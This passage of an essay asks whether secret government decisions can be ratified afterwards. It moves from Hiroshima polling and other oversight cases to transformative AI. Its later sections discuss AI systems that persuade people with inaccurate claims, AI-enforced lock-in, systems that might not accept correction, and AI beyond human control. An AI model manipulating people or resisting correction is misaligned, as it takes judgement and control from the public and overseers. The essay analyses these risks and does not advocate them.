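|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Gallup | 85% | 10% | 5% | 89% |
| July 1990 | Gallup | 53% | 41% | 6% | 56% |
| July 1995 | Gallup | 59% | 35% | 6% | 63% |
| July 2005 | Gallup | 57% | 38% | 5% | 60% |
| February 2015 | Pew Research Center | 56% | 34% | 10% | 62% |
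| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | 35% | 31% | 34% | 53% |

Much of the fall from 56 to 35 percent between 2015 and 2025 probably comes from a change of method. Pew interviewed people by telephone in 2015. In 2025 it questioned 2,514 people, mostly online, and offered "not sure" as an answer, which a third of them chose. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) notes this difference. Among people with a view, approval fell by nine points, to 53 percent. In the four earlier readings from 1990 to 2015 it had stayed between 56 and 63 percent. The large drop came during the 45 years between Gallup's first two readings.

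Wording affects poll results even within a single year. A 2005 opinion article in The Washington Times lamented an AP-Ipsos poll from that March, in which 47 percent approved of the atomic bombings and 45 percent disapproved. Four months later, Gallup found 57 percent approval. *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, mentions a 2015 poll with 46 percent approval, ten points below Pew's figure for the same year.

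Gallup has attributed the 85 percent figure partly to the end of the war, saying that it polled shortly after the emperor announced the surrender. However, its own table dates the interviews to 10–15 August, and the surrender came on the 14th in Washington, so most people may have answered before it. Japan had already offered to surrender on one condition, though, and people knew the end was close.

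Two other questions come closer to requests for consent. Pew Research Center's *70 years after Hiroshima, opinions have shifted on use of atomic bomb* (2015) reports that in September 1945 the National Opinion Research Center asked people what they would have done if the decision had been theirs. Forty-four percent would have bombed one city at a time, 23 percent would have wiped out cities in general, 26 percent would have dropped the bomb where nobody lived, and 4 percent would not have used it.

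Thirty percent would have spared the cities, at least at first, only weeks after 10 percent had told Gallup that they disapproved of the bombing. Most of the 30 percent in effect chose the demonstration that the Franck Report proposed, without knowing of the report. Two-thirds still chose to bomb cities, which is evidence against the report's guess that Americans would have objected, though these respondents answered after the bomb had apparently worked.

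In 1995 Gallup asked a similar question. Half of Americans said they would have tried some other way to make Japan surrender, and 44 percent would have ordered the bombing. Yet in July of that year, 59 percent approved of the bombing. Many people evidently approved of a decision they would not have made themselves. That is a sensible attitude towards a president long dead, but counting the 59 percent as consent would include people who would have refused if given the choice.

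None of these questions was about the secrecy or whether Truman should have asked anyone first. The polls measure opinion only of the attack, the one decision of the four that nobody could reverse.

### Stimson's article

The government had also given the public reasons for its verdict. The most influential statement of them was "The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb", which Henry Stimson, by then retired, published in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. Criticism had grown during 1946, when *The New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's account of six survivors of Hiroshima, and the Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the bomb. Conant worried that teachers would pass these doubts on to the next generation, and he pressed Stimson to write the article. McGeorge Bundy, the son of one of Stimson's wartime aides, helped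 draft it, and former colleagues supplied material.

Stimson wrote that invading Japan might have caused more than a million casualties among American forces alone. He said the Interim Committee had rejected both a warning and a demonstration as impractical, and he called the bombing "our least abhorrent choice". Historians have since disputed the casualty figure, because some planning papers from June 1945 gave much lower ones. The 2005 *Washington Times* article still put likely American casualties at between 200,000 and a million.

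The article was more than propaganda, because Stimson printed his memorandum to Truman of 25 April 1945 and described the committee's advice, which told readers more about how officials had reached the decision than Truman's announcement had. It came closer to the candid public account that Gross demanded than anything else offered by someone in Stimson's position. But it appeared 18 months after the bombing and six months after the Atomic Energy Act, and Stimson was asking readers to agree with a decision, not to vote on it. The people who had made the decision also chose which papers to print.

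The article could not have produced the approval of August 1945, which came before it. Its effect on later opinion is hard to measure, since Gallup's series has no reading between 1945 and 1990. If the article worked as Conant hoped, it slowed the decline in approval but did not prevent it.

### A verdict that keeps changing

A defender of ratification could cite the same polls as evidence for it. If Americans had merely rationalized what their government did, approval should have stayed near 85 percent. Instead it fell by about a third, despite a famous article by a respected statesman and decades of schoolbooks. The public has evidently kept judging the decision, and its approval is worth more because people can withdraw it.

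This point has some merit. Laurin measured a shift over days, and her work does not imply that it lasts for decades. The large "not sure" group of 2025 may also be a healthy sign, because only 29 percent of the people Pew surveyed said they knew a lot about the bombings.

But much of the change probably comes from new people joining the public rather than from people changing their minds. In 2015, 70 percent of Americans over 65 said the bombing was justified, compared with 47 percent of those under 30. Hardly anyone who answered in 2025 was an adult in 1945. The defender can reply that a nation outlives its members, as an owners' association does when flats change hands. But a verdict that each generation can revise is closer to what Owen calls vindication than to ratification.

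People judging the decision later also have less power to act on their judgement. In the 2025 survey, 69 percent of Americans said that the development of nuclear weapons had made the world less safe, and 10 percent said safer. Two-thirds thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead efforts to reduce nuclear weapons. In 1946, a Congress with those views would have had nine American bombs to deal with and no foreign ones. By 2025, nine countries had nuclear weapons, and Congress could not dismantle the other eight countries' arsenals.

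## Does the prospect of later judgement restrain secret decisions?

Later judgement might be useful even when it comes too late to change anything. Officials who expect the public to learn what they did may check their estimates, reject plans they would be ashamed to explain, and keep records in case they need to defend themselves. Gross's model relies on this, since he hopes uncertainty about the public's verdict will make officials hesitate.

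The rival claim is that expecting later judgement distorts decisions. Officials who fear blame may hide what they did, avoid any step that would look weak, or continue a failing project in the hope that success will excuse it. If people judge decisions partly by how they turn out, as the experiments on outcome bias found, officials have reason to care more about visible results than about choosing well.

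### Byrnes's warning

On 3 March 1945 James Byrnes, then director of war mobilization, sent Roosevelt a memorandum about the bomb project. Byrnes had spent ten years in the Senate, so he knew how Congress treated waste. He wrote that spending was approaching $2 billion with no firm assurance that the project would produce anything. Congressional committees had cooperated in secret hearings, he wrote, and might continue to while the war lasted. But he warned that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism".

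Investigators had plenty to ask about. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information, the investment that Roosevelt approved in December 1942 eventually passed $2 billion, but Vannevar Bush's report to him that month had itemized only $0.5 billion.

Byrnes recommended a review by a few scientists with no ties to the project, instead of pressing on to avoid embarrassment. He warned that even eminent scientists might continue a project rather than admit that it had failed, and he suggested that the work might go on at a smaller scale. In this case the prospect of later judgement led a senior official to ask for an independent check while the President could still act on it, as defenders of such judgement hope it will.

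The check never took place. In his 1947 article, Stimson quoted his diary for 15 March 1945, when he and Roosevelt discussed a memorandum from someone alarmed by rumours of extravagance. Stimson did not name the writer, but the memorandum's proposal for a review by outside scientists closely matches Byrnes's. Stimson called the memorandum nervous and rather silly, and answered it with a list of the distinguished scientists already at work, including four Nobel laureates. The list was a poor answer to a warning that eminent scientists might be unwilling to admit failure.

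### Success as a defence

General Groves and his colleagues joked about what Congress would do to them. In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves recalled that General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, advised him to buy a house near the Capitol. Somervell was thinking of buying the one next door, since they would both spend the rest of their lives before congressional committees. Groves also recalled Jack Madigan, an engineer on Patterson's staff, saying that if the project succeeded there would be no investigation, and if it failed, "they won't investigate anything else". Madigan had seen the danger of an inquiry himself. The War Department memorandum shows that he was at the meeting where Representative Engel threatened to demand one.

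Madigan's remark explains why fear of an investigation can keep a bad project going. Suppose an investigation would lower an official's reputation by 100 points, only success can prevent one, and he now gives the project a 10 percent chance. He loses 100 points for certain if he stops, but 90 on average if he continues. Continuing is better for him however poor the odds are, and the public pays for the attempt.

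Congress's behaviour after the war roughly fits the prediction. In 1947 the Senate committee that Truman had once chaired held widely reported hearings on Howard Hughes. His companies had received about $40 million in contracts for two types of aircraft and delivered neither in time for the war. Congress held no comparable inquiry into the Manhattan Project, which had cost about fifty times as much. The comparison is imperfect, because some senators had political and commercial reasons to pursue Hughes.

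Congress was also easier to deal with during the war than the jokes imply. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves said that when the Army wanted to move surplus construction money into the project, the committee's leaders told the other members, "This is all right, don't ask any questions." The officials faced little scrutiny while spending the money, but they expected a great deal of it if the project failed.

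### Did the cost press towards use?

Some historians have argued that officials felt they had to use the bomb to justify its cost. In reminiscences published after his death, the physicist Leo Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him on 28 May 1945 that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Stimson's aide Harvey Bundy remembered Stimson joking, when the New Mexico test succeeded, that he would now not go to prison at Fort Leavenworth for spending so much. Stimson wrote in his 1947 article that only the production of a military weapon could have justified the wartime expense.

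The historian Stanley Goldberg argued in a 1995 article, *Racing to the Finish*, that concern about the money spent and about reputations played a large part in the hurry to use the bombs before Japan surrendered. J. Samuel Walker, in *Prompt and Utter Destruction* (1997), counted justifying the cost among five considerations behind the bombing, but thought the main one was ending the war as early as possible.

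The Stanford historian Barton Bernstein gives less weight to the wish to justify secret spending. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, concluded that Truman used the bomb mainly to end the war promptly and save American lives. Policymakers had assumed from the start that it was a legitimate weapon, so they never seriously considered whether to use it. The article mentions the $2 billion cost mainly to explain why Truman could not easily have shared the bomb with the Soviet Union, since Americans might later have punished him for giving it away. Bernstein (2005), in *Why We Dropped the Bomb*, included justifying "the secret expenditures" among the results leaders hoped for, along with punishing Japan and making the Soviets more tractable. He still thought use was virtually inevitable because leaders saw several advantages in it and no drawbacks.

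Much of the evidence for the cost motive also comes from after the bombing. Bernstein (2023) warns in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History* that officials' statements after Hiroshima may suggest what they thought before it but cannot establish it. His examples are military men who later called the bombing unnecessary, but the warning applies equally to the recollections of Groves, Szilard and Bundy. Szilard's account is especially uncertain. Bernstein notes that Szilard changed another part of his story between 1949 and 1960, and that Byrnes reportedly disputed his version of the meeting. Byrnes's memorandum does date from five months before the attack, but it is about failure and does not propose using the bomb to satisfy Congress.

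The New Mexico test also weakened the motive. Anders (1988) writes in *Who Approved the Trinity Test* that it showed conclusively that the project was "not an expensive failure". After 16 July officials could have answered a charge of waste by proving that the weapon worked. They would still have faced the harder question of why they had not used it to shorten the war. Fear of an inquiry probably did more to speed up production and keep outside reviewers away than to settle whether to bomb a city.

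### Fear of other verdicts

Officials had more reason to fear being blamed for American deaths than for wasted money. Bernstein asks how Truman could have explained to ordinary Americans that he had the bomb but held it back, perhaps prolonging the war. Bernstein also thinks that when the four scientists on the Interim Committee's panel considered the Franck Report's proposal for a demonstration, they were wary of recommending a change of tactics because they might be blamed if it failed.

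Expected public reaction also limited what Truman would offer Japan. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, urged him to promise that the Japanese could keep their emperor, which Grew thought might bring surrender sooner. On 18 June Truman told his advisers that he did not feel he could act then to change public opinion on unconditional surrender. Cordell Hull, a former secretary of state, warned that the promise might stiffen Japanese resistance and, if it failed, cause political trouble at home. Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July, then removed it from the Potsdam Proclamation. The military chiefs had their own objections to the wording. Bernstein thinks the administration was probably wrong to delay the promise, though he rejects the charge that it did so in order to use the bomb.

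This was arguably accountability working as it should. Most Americans wanted to save their own soldiers, and a president who expected them to judge him gave great weight to those soldiers' lives. But it also shows that expected judgement makes officials careful only about the people who will judge them, and Japanese civilians would have no say in Truman's future.

The prospect of later judgement had some influence in one case, because Stimson cared what the Japanese would think after the war. He removed Kyoto, the old capital, from the list of targets. On 24 July he told Truman that bombing it would be a "wanton act" that might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union, and Truman agreed emphatically. Groves, who had wanted to bomb the city, still regarded Stimson's action as interference in an early 1960s interview that Wellerstein has published.

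Stimson's concern for reputation did not extend to the atomic bomb. On 6 June he had told Truman that he wanted precision bombing because he did not want the United States to "get the reputation of outdoing Hitler in atrocities". He also wanted the air force to leave some areas undamaged so that the new bomb's strength would be evident there.

### Colaresi's study

A few well-documented decisions cannot show how officials usually behave. *A Boom with Review* (2012), by the political scientist Michael Colaresi, offers broader evidence by comparing democracies. Colaresi collected data on three kinds of institution that can expose national security secrets after the event: freedom of information laws that cover security matters, legislatures' oversight powers, and press freedom.

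Colaresi then used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates competitors' strength from the results of their contests, to test whether democracies with stronger oversight tended to have greater ability in international disputes. The model gives each competitor an ability score, and a competitor's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of both scores. A country with a score of 3 would therefore beat a country with a score of 1 three times in four.

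Colaresi found that democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win than democracies without it, and were expected to inflict more casualties on the enemy. They were most likely to win when they had both competitive elections and institutions that later revealed classified information. Colaresi presents this as an answer to people who think openness makes democracies weak. Leaders can keep a secret during a crisis, and citizens have some reason to trust them because the secret will come out.

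The finding is evidence against the view that accountability must harm security, but it is weaker evidence that accountability restrains anyone. Colaresi measured victories and enemy casualties, and a government could do well on both while making decisions its own citizens would condemn. Leaders who expect exposure may choose only disputes they are likely to win. That would be a form of restraint, but it would depend on their chance of winning more than on whether their cause was good.

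Causation is also uncertain, because rich and secure democracies may find it easier both to win disputes and to tolerate disclosure. These institutions change slowly, so much of the comparison is likely to be between countries that differ in other ways. An average across disputes is also weak evidence about weapons programs that nobody outside the government knows about. In 1945 the United States had no freedom of information law, and no congressional committee had a legal right to know about the bomb.

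In *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis*, Bell and Machain (2018) noted that they knew of no empirical support for the claim that democracies with more retrospective oversight can keep more secrets in the present. They examined the claim using data on military mobilizations that governments carried out privately.

Formal powers may also be a poor guide to how closely anyone will examine a decision. The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) reports large differences in oversight among countries with the same type of democracy. It attributes them to the number and focus of the oversight bodies and to how much control the executive has over those bodies. Some overseers also prefer not to know about secret decisions. Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, writes in a review of Colaresi's later book that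 citizens and decision makers in all democracies widely abdicate responsibility for covert operations.

In the United States, scrutiny depends partly on elections. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, found that congressional committees review the policies of an earlier president from the other party once a friendly president is in office. An official can therefore expect close scrutiny if his opponents win, and may hope to avoid it otherwise.

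### Immunity for the telephone companies

Even a determined inquiry can fail if the legislature removes the penalty. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without the warrants the law required. Telephone companies helped, and after the *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, customers brought about forty lawsuits against them.

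Congress ended most of these suits in July 2008 with the FISA Amendments Act. It required courts to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written assurance that the program was lawful and authorized by the President. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but not whether the program had been legal. The House passed the bill by 293 to 129 and the Senate by 69 to 28.

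Supporters of indemnity argued, reasonably, that the companies had trusted the government in an emergency and that others would refuse to help next time if lawsuits ruined these ones. But those lawsuits were among the few ways to get a court to examine the program, because the government could claim that suits against it would expose state secrets.

Gross expected officials' fear of lawsuits to bring their conduct before the legislature, and to some extent it did. Congress ordered the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review the program, but it granted the immunity before the review took place. Russ Feingold, one of the few senators who had received a full briefing, warned his colleagues that they would regret the vote when more became public. A federal judge dismissed the main group of cases in June 2009, a month before the inspectors general published their unclassified report.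 A company asked to help with the next secret program could reasonably conclude that a written assurance would protect it.

### The interrogation tapes

Officials can also destroy the evidence. In 2002 CIA officers at a secret prison in Thailand videotaped the interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, both of whom they waterboarded. Michael Hayden, the agency's director, later said the tapes had been meant as an internal check on the program in its early stages.

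In November 2005, a week after the *Washington Post* reported the existence of the secret prisons, Jose Rodriguez, the head of the CIA's clandestine service, had the 92 tapes destroyed against the advice of White House and CIA lawyers. He did so because he expected the public to judge what the tapes showed. According to an internal email written the next day, which the government released in 2010, he thought destroying them would cause far less trouble than if the public ever saw them.

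The interrogators had also prepared for judgement before they began. In August 2002 the agency, fearing prosecution, obtained a Justice Department opinion that its proposed methods would not break the law against torture. This protection allowed the interrogations to go ahead. In 2009 the attorney general, Eric Holder, said he would not prosecute officers who had followed such advice in good faith.

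Rodriguez's calculation was only partly right. The Justice Department announced in 2010 that it would bring no charges over the tapes. But their destruction, which became public in December 2007, led the Senate Intelligence Committee to look into the interrogations. The committee opened a full investigation in 2009, after Democrats had won the White House, and its staff reviewed more than six million pages of records. These had survived because the agency kept cables in many places, which made them much harder to destroy than one set of tapes. The committee's summary, published in December 2014, described the methods as ineffective and harsher than the agency had admitted. Colaresi responded that the CIA needed more oversight, while Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014) argued that Congress would have to make it work.

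### What the judge will look at

In a 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive who had to give $10 million in research money to one of a company's two divisions. Later they divided another $20 million. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division more of the new money than students who had inherited the same bad choice from a predecessor. Byrnes feared that eminent scientists would behave the same way.

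Itamar Simonson and Staw later found that people put less money into a failing course of action when they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than its result. The participants were students spending imaginary money, but Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's wider review of experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), reached a similar conclusion. People think more carefully when they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy, cares about the process and has not revealed its own opinion. If they have already committed themselves, they mostly look for ways to defend what they did.

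The investigation that the bomb's makers feared met few of these conditions. It would have come after they had spent the money, they knew what Congress thought of waste, and they expected investigators to ask whether the bomb had worked. The review that Byrnes proposed would have met more of them, since outsiders would have examined the scientists' reasoning while Roosevelt could still change course. The example of Ralph Bard on the Interim Committee is a small sign that outsiders see things differently. He was the only member who eventually called for an explicit warning to Japan and, as Bernstein notes, one of the few who had probably not known about the bomb before joining.

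Later judgement is most likely to restrain officials when they know from the start that someone independent will examine their reasons, whether or not the project succeeds, and when they cannot control the records. A careful record then helps an official even if the project fails, because it can show that he chose sensibly. If he expects scrutiny only after a failure, he has reason to pursue a visible success and to hide any failure.

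## Which decisions about transformative AI could be ratified afterwards

The prospect of later judgement can restrain officials only if somebody will be able to judge them. That was hardly in doubt with the atomic bomb. Congress could rewrite Roosevelt's and Truman's plans, and the public has argued about Hiroshima for eighty years. A government that developed transformative AI in secret might also leave a legislature and a public able to judge it, but some of its decisions could deprive the public of the means to do so, even if nobody intended that.

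### Degrees of irreversibility

A decision is irreversible if no later decision can undo its main effects without unacceptable losses. Losses vary, and people disagree about which are acceptable, so irreversibility comes in degrees. If the owners dislike the treasurer's purchase in September, they can resell the land and lose the legal fees. If she has already felled a two-hundred-year-old oak on it, they can plant another, but none of them will see it full-grown. If she has mortgaged the whole building and the bank has evicted everyone, there is no longer an owners' meeting that could ratify or reject her decision.

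Undoing a decision may also require other people's consent. Congress could have closed the bomb plants by itself in 1946, but it could not have set up international control without Stalin's agreement.

Delay makes a decision harder to reverse, and with AI the difficulty might grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do researchers' work would probably compress a century of technical progress into less than a decade. In its example, where the last century runs ten times faster, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later.

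Legislatures would not speed up to match the pace of AI research. Congress took almost a year to pass the Atomic Energy Act. If weapons technology had advanced ten times faster during that year, members would have started by debating a handful of American bombs and ended by voting in a world with hydrogen bombs and a Soviet arsenal. The forecast of such rapid progress may be wrong, since slow experiments and factories could hold AI research back, but even a threefold speed-up would make it hard for a legislature to keep up.

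### South Africa's six bombs

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told the South African Parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and had since dismantled them. An earlier government had decided in 1974 to develop a small deterrent, and de Klerk ended the program soon after he took office in 1989. By the time South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, workers had taken the bombs apart and melted down their enriched uranium. International inspectors later compared the uranium with the production records and found no sign that any was missing.

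Building a weapon does not by itself prevent a later decision to give it up. If the South African public had discovered its government's bombs in 1989 and hated them, it could have had them destroyed in under two years. But South Africa had advantages that the United States lacked in 1946. It had only a few bombs, it had never used one, and no neighbour had built its own in response. The threat that had worried its leaders, Soviet and Cuban forces in southern Africa, was also fading.

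The case is much weaker as a model of ratification. De Klerk disclosed the bombs when nothing about them was left to decide. Officials had already destroyed the technical drawings and many of the policy papers. The Parliament he addressed excluded the Black majority, who could not vote in a national election until April 1994. A 1993 law on weapons of mass destruction governed future conduct, as the Atomic Energy Act had.

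Giving up an AI system would also be harder to prove than giving up nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a trained model is a file, and a government that says it has deleted the file cannot show that no copy exists. The data centres that train large models are easier to inspect, so a country could probably prove more easily that it had stopped building new systems than that it had given up an old one.

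### Four ways later judgement can fail

Sometimes nobody can undo what officials have done, as with the bombing of Hiroshima. This is the mildest of the four failures, because people can still condemn the act and forbid officials from repeating it.

A public can also lose the power to act. Its members may know exactly what happened and disapprove of it, but be unable to change anything through elections, courts or strikes.

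In other cases, what people are judging has shaped their judgement. Their approval may be sincere and still not show whether they would have agreed beforehand. This failure is the hardest to notice because it looks like a successful ratification.

Finally, there may be nobody left to judge the decision. A large nuclear war could already cause this, and many AI researchers fear that AI systems beyond human control could too.

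After Truman's decisions, Americans could not undo Hiroshima and were perhaps too relieved by victory to judge it coolly, but they kept most of their power to act. That power is less secure with transformative AI.

### AI as an advocate

A government asking for approval of a secret AI project might use the project's own systems to help argue its case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how persuasive current systems are. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader.

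AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

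Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

A vote to ratify a secret decision should come soon after the reason for secrecy has passed, but a persuasive campaign would move opinion most at that time. Waiting six months would remove most of the effect of one conversation, but not most of the effect of an assistant that people consult every day.

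The experiments used paid volunteers talking to strangers, and they measured shifts on a 100-point scale, not in votes. Opponents of a secret project could use AI too, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds the systems can decide which positions they will argue for. People could read Stimson's 1947 article or ignore it, whereas officials who controlled the most capable AI could have it argue their case to every citizen and patiently answer each objection. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people could grow so suspicious of clever arguments that they dismiss true ones. They would presumably dismiss an honest disclosure too.

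### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state of affairs that keeps itself in place and shuts out alternatives for a very long time. Past regimes have rarely achieved it, because founders die, successors reinterpret their wishes, officials disobey, and foreign armies invade.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as humans could remove these sources of change. A regime could store its values in AI systems, which don't age, and consult the original version whenever a dispute arose. It could keep many copies and correct any that drifted. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption in a year, independently of the others, and the regime restores them all annually to the version most of them share. The chance of losing the original in a given year is then about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five.

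Copies of the same AI could then run the police, the army and the civil service. If the regime also faced no rival strong enough to overthrow it, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it would become technically feasible for its institutions to pursue the same values for millions of years or longer. They don't claim that anyone will do this.

Definitions of lock-in differ in how much they assume. One collected in *What is lock in* covers any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time, so the eradication of smallpox might count. The same essay gives Riedel's narrower version, in which a single AI decision-maker stands at the top of the world order and its values never change.

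Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he called his own treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". This doubt about lock-in matters less for ratification than for his larger argument, because a much shorter period would be enough to prevent a vote. If a regime kept itself in place for forty years, most of the adults in whose name it had acted would die without voting on its decisions.

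MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how two governments might set up AI systems to enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. If such systems had enforced the Quebec Agreement, Congress's 1946 vote would have had no effect on it.

### The argument for not waiting

The case for secrecy starts from the same fear of permanence. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would start its own project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 2027 or 2028. He argued that once AI systems could do AI research, progress might speed up so much that a lead of a few months would be decisive. He thought private companies could not protect such systems from Chinese spies, and that it was reckless to leave control of them to chief executives. He also thought a larger lead would be safer,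 since a country a year or two ahead could slow down to fix problems, while one only two months ahead would feel it had to press on.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI.

Defenders of such a project can argue that waiting for permission could be the irreversible choice, because if a hostile dictatorship gets superintelligence first, a democracy may be unable to undo that with any later vote. An honest report afterwards would then be the best the government could offer. This argument is stronger than the one Roosevelt had, since a German bomb would have been terrible but probably would not have permanently decided who governed the world.

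The strength of the case for secrecy depends on how much risk secrecy removes and how much it adds. Suppose leaders think a year of open debate would raise the chance of the rival winning from 10 to 20 percent. Secrecy would avoid that ten-point increase, so it would be worthwhile only if it added less than ten points to the chance of an equally permanent disaster at home, such as the project's leaders keeping power for themselves or losing control of a system whose faults outsiders would have caught. The people who wanted the project would be making both estimates. The Manhattan Project carried on even after the Allies found out how little Germany had achieved.

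Leaders in Beijing can make the same argument about Washington, and evidence of one secret project strengthens the case for the other. Common Dreams reports a reply by Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company, to the claim that China will build superintelligence if America does not. He said that China is also worried about the danger and that giving up early on international policy is "a loser attitude". He may be too hopeful, but a government can only find out by asking the other side.

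A government could also disclose an AI project while keeping the technology secret. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to vote enormous sums for the project he predicted, so citizens would know it existed without knowing its technical details. Such a vote could authorize the project at the start. The risk of espionage is a reason to hide how a system works, but it does little to justify hiding that the government is building one or who will control it.

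### Pivotal acts

Some AI theorists have gone further and proposed that the first group to build a very powerful system should use it at once to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. They call this a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example, which he gave to illustrate how much power such an act requires, is destroying all the world's specialized AI chips.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against planning for such acts in his 2022 essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He argued that to everyone outside the group, the plan amounts to an intention to attack them. Rivals who suspect it will race harder and share less, and people inside the group will have reason to distrust one another, so the intention does damage even if nobody carries it out. Critch also doubts that one group would have to act alone, because a team with convincing evidence of danger could show it to others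 and persuade governments to impose limits together.

His alternative resembles the demonstration that the Franck Report proposed, and it has the same weakness of taking time and needing governments that will listen. If a reckless developer were weeks from releasing something that could kill everyone, a slow joint process might come too late, and many people would be glad that somebody had broken the rules. That would vindicate the group, but it would not show that the group had the right to act, still less that it should have prepared in secret for years on the assumption that the world would thank it.

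Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, questions the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. She thinks it usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. But when the head of an AI company releases a model, the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear weapons are not released to the public in this way, so she wants the government to make time to deal with the many threats that AI may pose.

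Her point complicates later approval too. Americans learned of the bomb on a single morning and could identify when the government decided to use it. Harm from AI may build up through thousands of separate uses, long after a company decides to release the model, so it may be hard to say exactly what the public is supposed to approve.

### What governments now do in secret

No government has acknowledged a secret project to build transformative AI, but that would be expected even if one existed. Governments do use the most advanced commercial models in secret work.

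TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that agreements in 2026 opened classified military networks to models and equipment from eight companies. The Pentagon had earlier relied on Anthropic's Claude models, which the military used during the conflict with Iran and in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company is contesting in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) reports that in September officials were close to moving all classified AI work to other suppliers and had begun to deploy advanced models tuned for military use.

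These programs are shallow secrets, because the public knows they exist but has trouble learning much more. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office after an executive order told agencies to use that term for all AI. The office's website now names only two officials. In November, spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence.

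Other details have come out against the Pentagon's wishes or only in outline. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to learn that the Pentagon wanted AI with "minimal refusal rates". *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes safety measures that the White House and AI companies were preparing in secret that August, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy.

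DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is starting a pilot program in which AI will help manage classified information. A Pentagon memo describes the current procedures for classifying and declassifying documents as outdated. Faster declassification would make it easier to judge secret decisions afterwards. The risk is that AI systems would also help decide what the public learns about the government's use of AI.

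Other steps were still plans or proposals when journalists reported them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that models in secret settings could read classified documents but not learn from them, and that the Pentagon wanted to allow such training after tests with unclassified data. No later report establishes that the military-tuned models learned from secrets. The commission's Manhattan-style program is still a recommendation. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would instead ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

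### Six decisions compared

The table applies the four tests to six decisions that a government or company might make in secret. Most of these decisions have not been made yet, so the answers are estimates.

| Decision | Can anyone undo the effects? | Can the public still act? | Is its judgement its own? | Will anyone be left to judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a secret state project | Mostly, but not the money spent or the rivals' response | Yes, if it finds out early | Yes | Yes |
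| Handing AI research to AI systems | Only for a time | While people still control the systems | Doubtful, if the systems explain themselves | Uncertain |
| Choosing a dominant system's values | Only if the system accepts correction | Only if the system accepts correction | Doubtful, if people rely on its advice | Probably |
| Using AI against a rival state | Some sabotage, but not deaths | Usually | Mostly | Yes, unless general war follows |
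| Releasing a model's weights | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Concentrating control in a few people | Only if they agree | No | Doubtful | Yes |

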